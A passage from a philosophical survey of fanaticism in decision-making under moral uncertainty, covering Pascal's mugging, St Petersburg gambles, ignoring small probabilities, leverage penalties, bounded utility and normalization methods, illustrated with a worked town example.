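Now suppose B is the value of events in the ancient Indus Valley, which years of research would reveal. Adding a known amount of value to both options shouldn't change their ranking, so the person would stop preferring the risky option whatever the research revealed. They know this in advance, but must prefer the risky option until the research is done. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

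In *Against anti‐fanaticism*, Tarsney (2024) argues that rejecting fanaticism in full generality conflicts with three plausible principles: preferences shouldn't run in a circle, a minimal dominance principle holds, and any outcome could be better or worse. According to a summary of the paper, an opponent of fanaticism always chooses to improve every outcome of a gamble rather than shift a little probability to an astronomically better one. A series of such choices can lead to a gamble that the opponent considers worse than the original. Tarsney concludes in favor of only a weak version of fanaticism.

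### When the small probability belongs to a moral theory

The devil's tickets all offer the same good, years of happy life. In the town example, the small probability is the agent's credence in T, and the good the agent would give up has value only according to L. Transitivity still applies, because it concerns the agent's overall preferences. But the premise about trades carries over only if we can compare a payoff according to T with a loss according to L. Stochastic dominance has the same limitation, because it needs a single ranking of outcomes, which L and T don't provide.

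Beckstead and Thomas avoid the need for such comparisons by using a theorem of John Harsanyi's. They make three assumptions:

- Each theory ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function.
- The agent's overall preferences do the same, with a utility function of their own.
- If every theory in which the agent has some credence ranks A at least as high as B, so does the agent. If one of those theories also ranks A strictly higher, the agent prefers A.

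The agent's utility function is therefore a weighted sum of the theories' functions, with positive weights. If one theory's function has no upper limit, neither does the sum, unless another theory's function cancels it by assigning the same payoffs negative values without limit. So an agent with any credence in a reckless theory is reckless too, even if it is nearly certain that timidity is correct.

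The size of the weight affects only how large the payoff must be. If s were a million times smaller, the venture that takes everything from the town would have to promise a million times as many lives at the same odds, but some number would still be enough.

An agent can avoid this result by rejecting one of the assumptions. My Favourite Theory violates the third, because it uses only one theory. Repeating range normalization for each choice violates the second, because no single utility function then represents the agent's preferences. Beckstead and Thomas say their result could reasonably count as an objection to using expected utility for moral uncertainty.

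### Pascal's mugging

Nick Bostrom's dialogue "Pascal's Mugging" shows how someone could exploit a fanatical agent. A stranger claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return for his wallet. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that this is true, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days in expectation. If he thinks it less likely, the stranger can promise more days. In Russell's sequel, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his true expected utilities, and the two consider how far this would help him avoid future muggings.

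Pascal would be safe if his probabilities fell faster than the stranger's promises grew, but standard ways of assigning probabilities don't guarantee this. Many theorists favour priors that give every computable hypothesis some probability, with less for hypotheses that take longer programs to describe. The largest number that a program of a given length can print grows faster than any computable function of that length. So if the prior shrinks at a computable rate, some hypotheses have payoffs far too large for their low probabilities to offset. Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that if an agent has such a prior, and its utility is an unbounded computable function of what it perceives, then the expected utility of every action is undefined, so the agent has trouble even without a mugger.

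### Gambles worth more than anything they can pay

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ units of value if this happens on toss n. The chance of that is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible result adds 1 to the expected value, and the total is infinite. Every result is finite, so the game is better than any result it can have.

Suppose an agent holds one such gamble and can pay a fee of 2 units to exchange its result for a fresh gamble. Whatever the result, the agent will pay, because the fresh gamble is still worth infinitely much after the fee. But before learning the result, it prefers the original gamble, which has the same odds and no fee. An agent that foresees this would pay 1 unit not to learn the result. Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs developed an argument of this kind, and Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* lists money pumps among the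 arguments against fanaticism.

Paul Christiano's impossibility results show that unbounded utilities cause trouble even when we don't calculate an infinite expectation. Take a series of prizes in which each is worse than a one-half chance of the next, such as 1, 3, 9, 27, ... lives. Gamble G gives the first prize with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. Now replace each prize with a one-half chance of the next. Every replacement is an improvement, so the new gamble should be better than G. But the new gamble gives nothing with probability 1/2, the second prize with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. This is G without the first prize, so it should also be worse than G. An agent with unbounded utilities has to give up one of the principles behind these two judgements.

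Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness leads to a similar conflict even without expected utility. Recklessness also makes any chance of an infinite payoff better than any finite good. They imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and who must divide their resources between building a utopia and searching for a way to achieve infinite value. Reckless descendants would probably spend nearly everything on the search and never stop.

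### Principles that count against both sides

In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument and Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies instructive but unpersuasive. The Indus Valley argument relies on the principle that if one option would be no better than another whatever the answer to some question, it is no better before anyone knows the answer. This principle and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false.

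The St Petersburg game shows why. Let A be one such gamble, and let B be an independent copy that pays 1 unit less. Once we learn what A pays, A is no better than B, because that amount is finite and B's expected payoff is infinite. By the principle about learning, A is no better than B beforehand either. But stochastic dominance makes A better, because it offers the same odds of prizes that are each 1 unit larger.

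The Indus Valley argument derives fanaticism from these two principles and a third, that adding a known amount of value to every outcome never changes a ranking. The first two already rule fanaticism out, so the three can't all be true, which seriously weakens the argument. Russell also shows that if gains far away can always make up for losses nearby, stochastic dominance conflicts with a stronger principle, that unaffected parts of the world never matter to a choice. Wilkinson replies in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that the premises of the argument about ancient Egypt can still be justified and that the argument remains compelling. This dispute doesn't affect the devil's chain, because the chain uses neither the principle about learning nor gambles with infinitely many results.

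### Whether the future has an expected value

If an agent were certain that its choices could affect no more than some fixed number of lives, every option would have a finite expected value and it would never face a St Petersburg game. It could still be led a long way down the devil's chain. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that our evidence doesn't justify that certainty.

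He models life in the distant future as separate clusters, perhaps in different galaxies. In any period, each cluster may found another or die out, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. As the universe expands, the clusters drift too far apart for one disaster to reach them all. The total value depends on how long all the clusters last, and on whether life in them is good or bad on average, which the model treats as equally likely. Enormous totals are improbable on this model, but their probability falls too slowly with size to keep the expectation finite. The good half of the distribution contributes infinity and the bad half minus infinity, so the expectation is undefined.

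The model is speculative, but if the agent gives it any probability above zero, the expected value of the whole future is undefined, and expected value theory can't rank any option above any other. Wilkinson thinks a sufficiently strong extension of the theory may be able to compare such options, though several existing extensions can't. A risk-sensitive theory might also compare them, but he doesn't endorse that solution.

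If T measured happy lives minus miserable ones over the whole future, the agent with the town would have this problem too. Multiplying an undefined value by a credence of 0.05, or of one in a billion, leaves it undefined. Without some extension of expected value, the agent would have no ranking of Serve, Mix and Expand.

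## Discounting small probabilities, penalizing large claims and bounding utility

An agent can keep tiny probabilities of vast stakes from deciding its choices by ignoring very small probabilities, starting out more sceptical of claims that it can affect a great deal, or limiting how large utilities can get. Philosophers have developed these remedies mostly for uncertainty about facts. MacAskill and colleagues expect the best remedy for factual uncertainty to be the best for moral uncertainty too, so they don't regard fanaticism as a special problem for MEC.

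### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the St Petersburg game, proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. More recently, Bradley Monton has argued that rational agents must do this, and Nicholas Smith that they may. In the simplest version, the agent ignores outcomes with probabilities below a threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then maximizes expected utility as usual. Under this rule, Pascal can refuse to give the mugger his wallet, and playing the St Petersburg game is worth only a modest amount.

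The best case for ignoring probabilities below some threshold is that sensible people already seem to do it. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) reports several proposed thresholds. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which such men usually ignore. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a man's daily risk of death at 47 and at 37. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks it can reasonably vary from person to person.

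The venture would take everything from the town for one chance in 52,000 of a billion new lives, and whether the agent goes ahead depends on which threshold it uses. Under Buffon's threshold it ignores that chance and leaves the town alone, and under Monton's it goes ahead. Under Condorcet's, the answer depends on which probability the agent compares with the threshold. The venture's 1 in 52,000 chance of success is large enough to count, but the lives have value only if T is right, and the probability that T is right and the venture succeeds is about 1 in a million, which is too small.

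More generally, whether an agent ignores a risk can depend on how finely it divides the outcomes. Suppose the agent ignores any outcome with a probability below 1 in 5,000, and a dam above the town has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing this year. The agent takes that danger seriously. But if it instead lists ten different ways the dam could fail, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, it ignores all ten and treats the dam as safe. Any outcome can be described in enough detail to put its probability below the threshold.

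Kosonen suggests counting two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other, so that ten equally bad floods count as one outcome. This repair fails if every result has a slightly different value, as when a dart could land on any point of a board and each point pays a different amount. The agent with the town could face the same problem if T is really a family of theories, one for every possible size of its unit, because the credence in each member may be below any threshold. The agent would then ignore T in every decision, even if their total credence in the family were 50 per cent.

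The simple rule also ignores improvements that cost nothing. It treats a tiny chance of a million dollars as no better than no chance at all. The agent can use the ignored outcomes to break ties, but Kosonen shows that this isn't enough. In her example the threshold is 3 per cent, and the agent compares two prospects:

| Probability | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
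| Prospect B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B never pays less than A and sometimes pays more. But the probability of $100 is below the threshold in both prospects. Once the agent ignores that outcome, A offers $10 with probability 50/99, worth $5.05, while B offers $10 with probability 49/98, worth $5.00. The agent therefore prefers A.

Ignoring improbable states instead of improbable outcomes avoids this mistake but can lead to cyclic preferences. Suppose a machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and the threshold is 2 per cent. Prospect A pays $1000 on 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise, B always pays $10, and C pays $1000 on 1 and $1 otherwise. Comparing them in pairs, the agent prefers A to B, because the two winning numbers together reach the threshold. It prefers B to C, because C's single winning number does not. But it also prefers C to A, because 1 and 2 now count as separate states, each below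 the threshold, and C pays a dollar more on the other 98 numbers.

### Trimming the tails

A better version, which Kosonen calls tail discounting, orders the possible results of a prospect from worst to best and cuts off a fixed amount of probability at each end. Because the amount is fixed, it no longer matters how finely the agent describes the results. With 3 per cent cut from each end, the two prospects in the table have equal value, and the tie-breaking rule selects B.

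But an agent that uses tail discounting can be led into paying to expose itself to disaster. Suppose it trims 1 per cent from each end and holds a ticket that pays $1 with probability 0.98. With probability 0.02, the ticket becomes a coin toss between winning $1 and losing $1,000,000. As a safeguard, the agent may decline the toss if it arises and receive nothing, and it knows that it would decline.

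Without the safeguard, there is a 1 per cent chance of losing a million dollars. Trimming the tail removes that outcome entirely, so the ticket seems to be worth exactly $1. With the safeguard, the worst result is a 2 per cent chance of getting nothing. Trimming removes only half of that probability, so the ticket is worth 97/98 of a dollar, or about 99 cents. The agent will therefore pay up to a cent to have the safeguard removed.

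This is a money pump, which Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* defines as a case where an agent knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free. Here the agent could have kept the ticket with its safeguard and never used the safeguard. It ends up paying because it violates the independence condition from the first section. It prefers getting nothing to taking the coin toss, but reverses that preference when both are mixed with the same 98 per cent chance of a dollar.

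Kosonen considers a repair called resolute choice, on which an agent makes a plan and keeps to it. The agent could plan never to use the safeguard and would then have no reason to pay for its removal. But if the coin toss arose, keeping to the plan would mean accepting an even chance of losing a million dollars to win one. Kosonen finds this unreasonable even for someone who values keeping to plans. Another repair is to measure gains and losses from what the agent already has and ignore only the largest changes. This removes the reversal for an agent that already holds the ticket without the safeguard, but not for one that is offered it. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, concludes that the money pump makes ignoring small probabilities less plausible.

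Small probabilities also add up. Under Buffon's threshold, the agent would ignore a 1 in 20,000 chance that a project will destroy the town. After 20,000 such projects, the town would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving. In reply to a similar objection, Smith and Monton say that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. That is sensible for one agent's repeated choices, but Kosonen describes a harder case with several agents. Many defence systems could try to deflect an asteroid, each with a tiny chance of success. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody tries, although together they would almost certainly have succeeded. The operators could consider their joint chance instead, but what each should do would then depend on how many others there were, even if the operators could not affect one another.

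A threshold helps only against hypotheses the agent barely believes, and every proposed threshold is far below the 5 per cent credence in T. Above the threshold, the agent is as fanatical as before. With Monton's threshold, the agent still prefers a 1 in a quadrillion chance of a large enough payoff to any finite good it could have for certain.

### Penalizing claims of large effects

A leverage penalty lowers the agent's prior probability for a claim in proportion to how much the claim implies the agent can affect. The economist Robin Hanson suggested it in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who coined the name "Pascal's Mugging" in 2007. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) develops the idea and examines its implications.

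Hanson justifies the penalty by arguing that few people can have sole control over the fate of many. If only a handful of the X people in a universe can each decide what happens to all X, a randomly chosen person's probability of being one of them is that handful divided by X. Multiplying this probability by X lives gives a handful of lives in expectation, however large X is. Unlike a threshold, the penalty has a justification other than avoiding the problems that large numbers cause.

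In the town example, the penalty applies to the factual claim that the budget can create R lives. Suppose the probability that T is right and the claim is true is 0.05 when R is 1000, and falls in proportion to 1/R as R grows. With s at 0.01, Expand scores 0.01 × R × 50/R, which is 0.5 for every R.

| R | Probability with the penalty | Expand without the penalty | Expand with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
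| 1000 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | 500 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 500,000 | 0.5 |

Mix stays at 7.8 and Serve at 9.5, so the agent serves the town however many lives anyone claims the budget could create. But the penalty doesn't determine the scale. If s were 1, Expand would score 50 and win for every R.

The main objection is that an agent with such a prior may be unable to learn. In Yudkowsky's story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). The victim gives this a probability of about one in a googolplex and refuses. The victim still refuses after the mugger tears open the sky, because overcoming such a prior would take on the order of 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, more than human senses could ever deliver. Later, the victim, who is a physicist, is shown simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy,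 but has to reject them because the equations imply that humanity's descendants could create a googolplex people.

Yudkowsky replies that the difficulty doesn't arise for numbers on the scale of the visible universe. Suppose the hundred billion people who have ever lived on Earth control the fate of 10⁸⁰ future centuries of life. The penalty gives this a prior probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸, which about 226 bits of evidence can overcome. If we take appearances at face value, almost no one outside Earth has experiences like ours, so looking around a room provides that evidence. He concludes that the penalty gives no reason to dismiss ordinary evidence that one person's work could matter a great deal.

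That reply also shows how little the penalty would protect the town. At R = 1,000,000, the agent initially gives the factual claim a probability of 1 in 1000. If it then sees evidence that is 26 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the probability rises to about 1 in 40, and the agent chooses Expand. A successful pilot project could easily provide such evidence. For larger R, the evidence needed is about the same, because the penalty and the stakes grow together. The penalty therefore stops a bare assertion about billions of lives from determining the agent's choices, but a real opportunity to create those lives still would.

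Evidence can change what the agent does even when the number of lives at stake is unimaginably large. Suppose the mugger promises N lives, the prior is 1/N, and the hole in the sky is a billion times as likely if the mugger is honest. Paying is then worth about a billion lives in expectation, whatever N is, so the victim hands over five dollars while remaining practically certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky finds this less foolish than ignoring the sky, but he is uneasy about it and would prefer to conclude that the prior was wrong. A reasoner with limited computing power can't work out everything its assumptions imply, so if it meets strong evidence for something it gave a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it should question those assumptions as well as update on the evidence. This applies only to evidence it has actually observed, so the mugger can't win the argument with a hypothetical.

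This is a reasonable description of how a careful person would react, but it doesn't give an agent a definite rule for revising its prior. Yudkowsky admits it is underspecified, and he calls the problem of choosing a prior for an AI "wide-open". He also thinks the leverage penalty needs to be combined with a penalty for complexity. If every claim to save N lives has probability 1/N, each contributes one life in expectation, and infinitely many such claims still add up to an infinite total. Giving less probability to claims that take longer to specify should make the total finite.

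The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends priors like these as the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger, but concedes that they may still favor some long-shot gambles.

### A ceiling on utility

If utility has an upper limit, no promise can be worth more than that limit, and a low enough probability makes any offer negligible. The devil's chain of trades stops being attractive once another tenfold increase in years adds almost no utility. The St Petersburg game then has a finite value. Kosonen points out that bounded utility is the orthodox view in decision theory, because standard sets of conditions for maximizing expected utility require it when gambles can have infinitely many outcomes.

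For the town, suppose T counts new lives only up to some ceiling, with s at 0.01 and R at 1,000,000.

| Ceiling on lives | Serve | Mix | Expand | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3000 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.5 | Serve |
| 30,000 | 9.5 | 22.6 | 15 | Mix |
| 1,000,000 | 9.5 | 207.6 | 500 | Expand |

The ceiling works best in the middle row, where Mix alone creates enough lives to reach it, so the agent gains nothing on T by taking the rest of the budget from the town. But someone has to choose the height of the ceiling. The most that T can add to the sum is 0.05 × s × the ceiling, so doubling the ceiling raises this limit as much as doubling s. If the agent has no reason to prefer one value of s to another, its choice of ceiling is just as arbitrary.

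A ceiling on utility also leads to strange choices near the top. Kosonen imagines a choice between two prospects that depend on a coin toss. In the first, heads brings a very large number of happy lives and tails gives one person a headache. In the second, heads brings vastly more happy lives and tails gives two people headaches. If the smaller number of lives is already close to the ceiling, the agent chooses the first prospect to avoid the extra headache. With a floor on how bad things can be, the agent would similarly accept many more miserable lives, at the same probability, for a chance of giving one more person a lollipop. Kosonen also proves that combining bounded utility with total utilitarianism sometimes recommends a prospect that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

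### One unbounded hypothesis

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, tests whether decision theory's remedies for fanaticism also work for MEC, as MacAskill and colleagues hope. Baker argues that bounding every theory's choice-worthiness fails because some theories an agent should take seriously, such as one form of total utilitarianism, are unbounded. A bounded version of that theory would be a different theory, and the agent would presumably keep some credence in the original.

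Any credence in an unbounded theory is enough for vast stakes to dominate, as Beckstead and Thomas showed. Suppose the agent splits its 5 per cent credence in T, giving 4.5 per cent to a version with a ceiling of 3000 lives and 0.5 per cent to the original. If the ceiling applied to all of T, the agent would always choose Serve. After the split, it chooses Serve until R reaches 27,500, Mix from there until about 253,000, and Expand above that. The ceiling on most of T raises the threshold for Expand by a factor of ten, the same factor by which it reduces the credence in the unbounded version.

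A defender of bounds might argue that a theory's choice-worthiness function is just the utility function it would be fitting for an agent to have, and that every rational utility function is bounded. Baker replies that it seems rational to value each additional happy day equally and to be risk-neutral in pursuing them. This gives an agent reason not to be certain that bounds are correct, though it doesn't prove them wrong. MEC is vulnerable unless the agent is certain of them.

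### Aversion to risk

An agent could instead leave the theories unchanged and combine them more cautiously. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility theory applies a risk function to the probability of doing better than the worst result. If the function squares probabilities, an even chance of 10 or nothing is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 instead of 5. Baker argues that large enough stakes still determine the choice unless the function reduces some positive probabilities to zero, in which case the approach has the same problems as ignoring small probabilities.

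With squared probabilities and s at 0.01, the agent in the town example switches from Mix to Expand at about 532,000 lives instead of 25,300. It still abandons the town if the number of lives is large enough.

Baker has more sympathy for a different proposal, which puts a ceiling on the agent's own utility for choice-worthiness. The agent first places all theories on a common scale, then applies a function such as

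U(x) = 100·tanh(x/100),

which is close to x for small values and levels off at 100 and −100. Baker's example gives credence 0.99999 to a moderate theory on which the options are worth 10 and 5, and 0.00001 to a fanatical theory on which they are worth 5 and 1,000,000. MEC selects the second option, by about 15 to 10. After applying U, the agent selects the first, by 9.97 to 5. This also works when the unbounded version of T is among the hypotheses, because the ceiling applies to every theory's values. At R = 1,000,000, the agent with the town would choose Mix, with 12.6 against 9.5 for Serve and 5 for Expand, and increasing R further would hardly change those scores.

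Baker calls this a plausible response but raises two objections. First, the ceiling can hide a large difference between two high-stakes theories. Suppose a theory with credence 0.49 puts 100,000 at stake and one with credence 0.51 puts 10,000 at stake. The ceiling reduces both amounts to 100, so the agent follows the second theory, although ten times as much is at stake on the first. A higher ceiling would fix this case, but the same problem would arise with larger stakes.

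The other objection is that an agent that takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether to be averse to risk. It would have some credence in plain MEC, on which the choice may matter enormously, and some in the bounded rule, on which it matters little. If it weighs these rules by their stakes, the fanatical theory regains its influence in the choice between rules. Baker suggests this might be avoidable if an agent should simply follow the correct decision theory, even when it is unsure which one that is. He leaves that view for future research, so whether the bounded rule is an adequate remedy remains an open question.

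### What an agent knows to be false

Under knowledge-first decision theory, an agent may exclude any possibility it knows to be false, even if it gives that possibility some probability. Perhaps Pascal knows that the mugger has no magical powers, but Baker argues that nobody knows that every high-stakes moral theory is false. Some serious philosophers have believed that certain acts are absolutely forbidden, and total utilitarianism may make the distant future overwhelmingly important.

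On the universal scale that MacAskill and colleagues defend, every theory has amplifications, which are separate theories that differ from the original only in the size of their stakes. The usual ways of testing theories can't tell an amplification from the original, because both give the same verdicts and explanations. A leverage penalty wouldn't help either, because an amplification doesn't increase the number of people the agent can affect.

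Baker also argues from the premise that knowledge requires a margin for error. If a theory first becomes fanatical when its stakes are multiplied by k, we can't know that the version at k is false merely because it is fanatical, since we would probably have judged a version just below k the same way. This argument protects theories near the boundary, but not one whose stakes are a trillion times higher. The argument from the similarity of amplifications is stronger.

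Kosonen finds a money pump here too. Suppose you know that you won't match all seven numbers in a lottery, but don't know that you won't match five. You hold a ticket that pays a modest prize for matching five or more. If you match five, someone will offer to swap it for a ticket that pays a huge prize for matching all seven. You would accept, because you would no longer know that the second ticket was worthless. But you would pay now to prevent the offer, because you still know that the second ticket is worthless.

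### Normalization and the remaining choice

Statistical normalization stops fanaticism, but Baker thinks this doesn't justify making MEC insensitive to how much is at stake. He imagines an agent with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion whose main teaching is to take it easy. Intuitively, the agent should devote far more effort to helping the poor than to bowling, but normalization gives the two views equal influence.

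This objection, like the earlier one to equal say, applies only if the theories' stakes can be compared. It is decisive against normalizing every set of theories, but much weaker against normalizing L and T as a last resort.

MEC's defenders could also accept fanaticism. Baker warns that they would then have to make research into high-stakes theories a top priority, including religious and mystical ones with infinite stakes, and live by whichever theory that research favoured. He grants that being fanatical doesn't make a theory false, but concludes that MEC looks significantly less plausible than rivals that avoid the problem, such as My Favourite Theory and the moral parliament. However, he gives little weight to the rivals' own defects. My Favourite Theory, for example, ignores the stakes, which is the same fault he finds in normalization.

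## Whether the available options may change the weights

Normalization divides T by its spread to keep it from dominating the decision, and the agent has to measure that spread over some reference set of options. The views differ first on whether that set may change with the available options. Suppose the agent discovers it could also Wreck the town, which is worth −90 on L and 0 on T. Wreck is by far the worst option on L and no better than Serve on T, so the agent would not choose it under either hypothesis.

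| | Without Wreck | With Wreck |
|---|---|---|
| s under range normalization | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| s under variance normalization | 0.0105 | 0.102 |
| Serve (range) | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Mix (range) | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Expand (range) | 0.5 | 5 |
| Choice under either method | Serve | Mix |

Adding Wreck increases L's range from 10 to 100 and leaves T's at 1000. The agent therefore acts as if its odds on T were ten times higher, though it has learned nothing about which hypothesis is right. The direction of the change is also strange, because finding a way to do the town great harm makes the agent less inclined to put the town first. Max-mean and the two methods that average absolute gaps still select Serve here, but also switch to Mix if Wreck is worth −230.

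### Leaving out options that nobody would choose

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory, called it "extremely unsatisfactory" that adding up utilities on a zero-to-one scale lets such options affect the result, as Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) report in *Quantifying Inefficiency*. They avoid the problem by measuring each person's range over the Pareto frontier, which leaves out any option if another option or lottery is better for at least one person and no worse for anyone else. Serve is better than Wreck on L and equal to it on T, so Wreck is left out and s returns to 0.01.

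They also prove that, apart from one overall unit, this scaling gives the only measure of social inefficiency that satisfies six conditions. One is that removing options does not change the differences between those that remain, provided each person's best option and worst undominated option are as good for them as before. Another is that everyone counts equally, so the proof would need some adjustment for theories with different credences.

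A small change to the options can undo the repair. If wrecking the town also freed enough money for 1001 new lives, one more than under Expand, no other option would beat it on both hypotheses. Wreck would rejoin the frontier, s would rise to about 0.0999, and the agent would choose Mix again. Wreck would then be the best option on T, so it would no longer be an option that nobody wants. But it is hard to see why one extra life should make L count for a tenth as much relative to T.

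*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) sets a weaker requirement, that society's ranking stay the same when preferences change over redundant acts. An act is redundant if everyone finds it exactly as good as some act in the remaining set. A coin toss between Serve and Expand is redundant if the agent can already choose lotteries. Wreck is not redundant, because every other option is better on L, so the requirement allows Wreck to change the scale.

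Bargaining has the same weakness if its fallback, or disagreement point, is the worst available result on each hypothesis, because including Wreck changes that point too. Nash's condition about removing unchosen options doesn't rule this out, since it applies only while the fallback stays fixed. Choosing the fallback independently of the available options would prevent the problem.

### Separate scales and cycles

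Narrow normalization measures each theory's spread over the options in the present decision, while broad normalization measures it over all the situations the agent might face. Both terms come from Amartya Sen. Lockhart's principle is a narrow method.

With only two options, all narrow methods recommend the same one. They make the gap between the options equally large on every theory that isn't indifferent, so the option favoured by theories with more total credence wins. An agent 95 per cent sure of L would therefore choose one more bench in the town's park over a thousand new lives. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, regard this kind of insensitivity to stakes as the most important objection to narrow methods. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but a narrow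 method treats the stakes as equal.

They also prove that narrow methods lead to cycles. The proof needs three theories and three options, which we can call a clinic, a school and a bridge:

| Option | Theory with credence 0.4 | Theory with credence 0.3 | Another theory with credence 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| School | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Bridge | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When the agent can build only one of two projects, theories with a total credence of 0.7 favour the school over the clinic, theories with a total credence of 0.7 favour the bridge over the school, and theories with a total credence of 0.6 favour the clinic over the bridge. The agent therefore prefers the school to the clinic, the bridge to the school, and the clinic to the bridge.

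When all three projects are available, the theories have the same spread, so no rescaling is needed. The bridge has the highest expected value at 1.1, compared with 1.0 for the school and 0.9 for the clinic. If the school becomes unavailable, the agent builds the clinic instead of the bridge, although nothing about either project has changed.

MacAskill and colleagues describe a manager in the same position, whose best candidate under the Borda rule changes when one of the other two withdraws. They still tentatively prefer narrow methods, although MacAskill and Ord reached the opposite verdict in their article with Cotton-Barratt, published the same year. One of their two main reasons for preferring narrow methods is that people can roughly survey the options in front of them but have no idea where those options rank among all conceivable ones. They also see no contradiction in a scale that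 changes between decisions, because they use normalization only when theories can't really be compared, so the scale isn't meant to represent the true stakes.

MacAskill and colleagues doubt that agents with cyclic preferences are vulnerable to money pumps, and cite Arif Ahmed's work on how such agents can regulate their own choices. Gustafsson replies that a very simple form of reasoning backwards from the last choice defeats Ahmed's strategy. MacAskill and colleagues also dismiss the worry that a changing set of options rewards tactical voting, because tactical voting requires misreporting a ranking, which a theory can't do.

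### Arrow's theorem

The rankings behind this cycle have the same pattern as those that produce cycles in a moral parliament. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* uses that pattern to introduce its subject. In Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, a community faces disarmament, cold war and hot war. Arrow expects it to choose repeatedly, sometimes with one alternative unavailable, just as the town might lose the chance to build its school.

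His theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more alternatives into a single social ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one alternative to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two alternatives depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No individual's preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.

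Setting a new scale for each pair of options meets the second condition, but the resulting preferences can form a cycle, so they aren't a ranking. Measuring spread over a larger set gives a ranking but violates the second condition, because the school then affects the choice between the bridge and the clinic. My Favourite Theory avoids both problems by making the most likely theory a dictator. L and T contain more information than rankings because they also fix the ratios between differences in value. Sen showed in 1970 that this extra information doesn't help unless something links one person's unit to another's. An exchange rate that doesn't depend on the options provides such a link, so the agent can compare any two options using only those options' values and the rate.

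### A scale for every situation

Broad normalization is meant to supply such a rate without assuming that the theories share a real unit. The agent assigns each menu of options a probability of being the one it faces, then rescales the theories so that they have the same expected range, or the same expected variance, across all the menus. In the town example, suppose the agent gives probability 0.9 to the menu without Wreck and 0.1 to the menu with it. L's expected range is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19, and T's is 1000. That sets s at 0.019 for both menus, so the agent chooses Serve from either one, and the cycles disappear as well.

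Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set the scale using a "fundamental prior", the fixed probabilities the agent started with before any evidence. They cannot use the agent's current probabilities, because those change as it learns what it can do, and the scale would change with them. The agent could then find that it ought to choose one option while knowing that it would afterwards wish it had chosen another.

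If the agent's prior probability of being able to wreck the town had been above about 94 per cent, s would exceed 0.095, and the agent would choose Mix from either menu. Two agents with the same credences in L and T and the same options could therefore be required to act differently because of what each once expected to be able to do. On a subjective view of probability, the prior is just a psychological fact about the agent, while on an objective view there are facts about what it should be, though philosophers have not agreed on them. Gustafsson finds it implausible that the right choice now should depend on past priors, and cites Marcus Pivato's complaint that the prior has no justification beyond making the theory work.

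The prior is also hard to know. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are stating what makes a choice correct, which needn't be a procedure anyone can follow. That is a reasonable answer in moral philosophy, but an agent that must compute its choices needs a procedure, so someone has to write down or approximate a prior for it.

If utility is unbounded, T's influence can also depend on how quickly the prior's probabilities fall as the stakes grow. Suppose the prior makes each doubling of the number of lives at stake one third as probable as the last. The average number of lives is then finite, because each doubling contributes two thirds as much as the one before, but the variance is infinite, because the squares quadruple each time and contribute four thirds as much. Dividing T by an infinite spread would leave it with no influence. If each doubling were one fifth as probable, the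 variance would be finite and T would keep some influence. The agent would need a good reason to choose one fifth over one third, and it may have almost no evidence about either.

### Worse on every theory

Gustafsson objects that an agent can end up worse off according to every theory. His objection doesn't depend on cycles, which might seem tolerable to someone who rarely meets the same options twice. It applies to My Favourite Theory, which he and Torpman defended in 2014, and to My Favourite Option, the Borda rule, and narrow range and variance normalization.

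In one version of his example, an agent has credence 0.5 in each of two theories, M and N. It knows that a new argument will soon raise its credence in one of them to 0.6, but it doesn't know which one. It will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a bold option whose value depends on which theory the argument supported.

| The argument favours | Credence in M | Credence in N | Bold on M | Bold on N |
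|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5 | 1 |
| N | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 5 |

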